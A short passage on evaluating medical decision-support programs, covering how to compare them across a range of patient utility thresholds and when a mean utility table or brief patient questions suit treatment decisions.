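| Range of utilities | Test cases with known diseases or a gold-standard distribution | For which preferences is the program useful? |

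Evaluators comparing programs should start by trying a range of utilities, which they can do without interviewing anybody. If the same program is better at every plausible threshold, they don't need to know what patients prefer. But if one program is better below some threshold and another is better above it, they need at least a rough idea of how many patients have thresholds on each side of that point.

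For treatment decisions, the mean table is a reasonable default when a patient can't or doesn't want to answer questions. Brief questions are better for other patients whose best treatment is in doubt. There may be few of them, since the evidence left little doubt about the treatment in most of Heckerman's 1988 cases.
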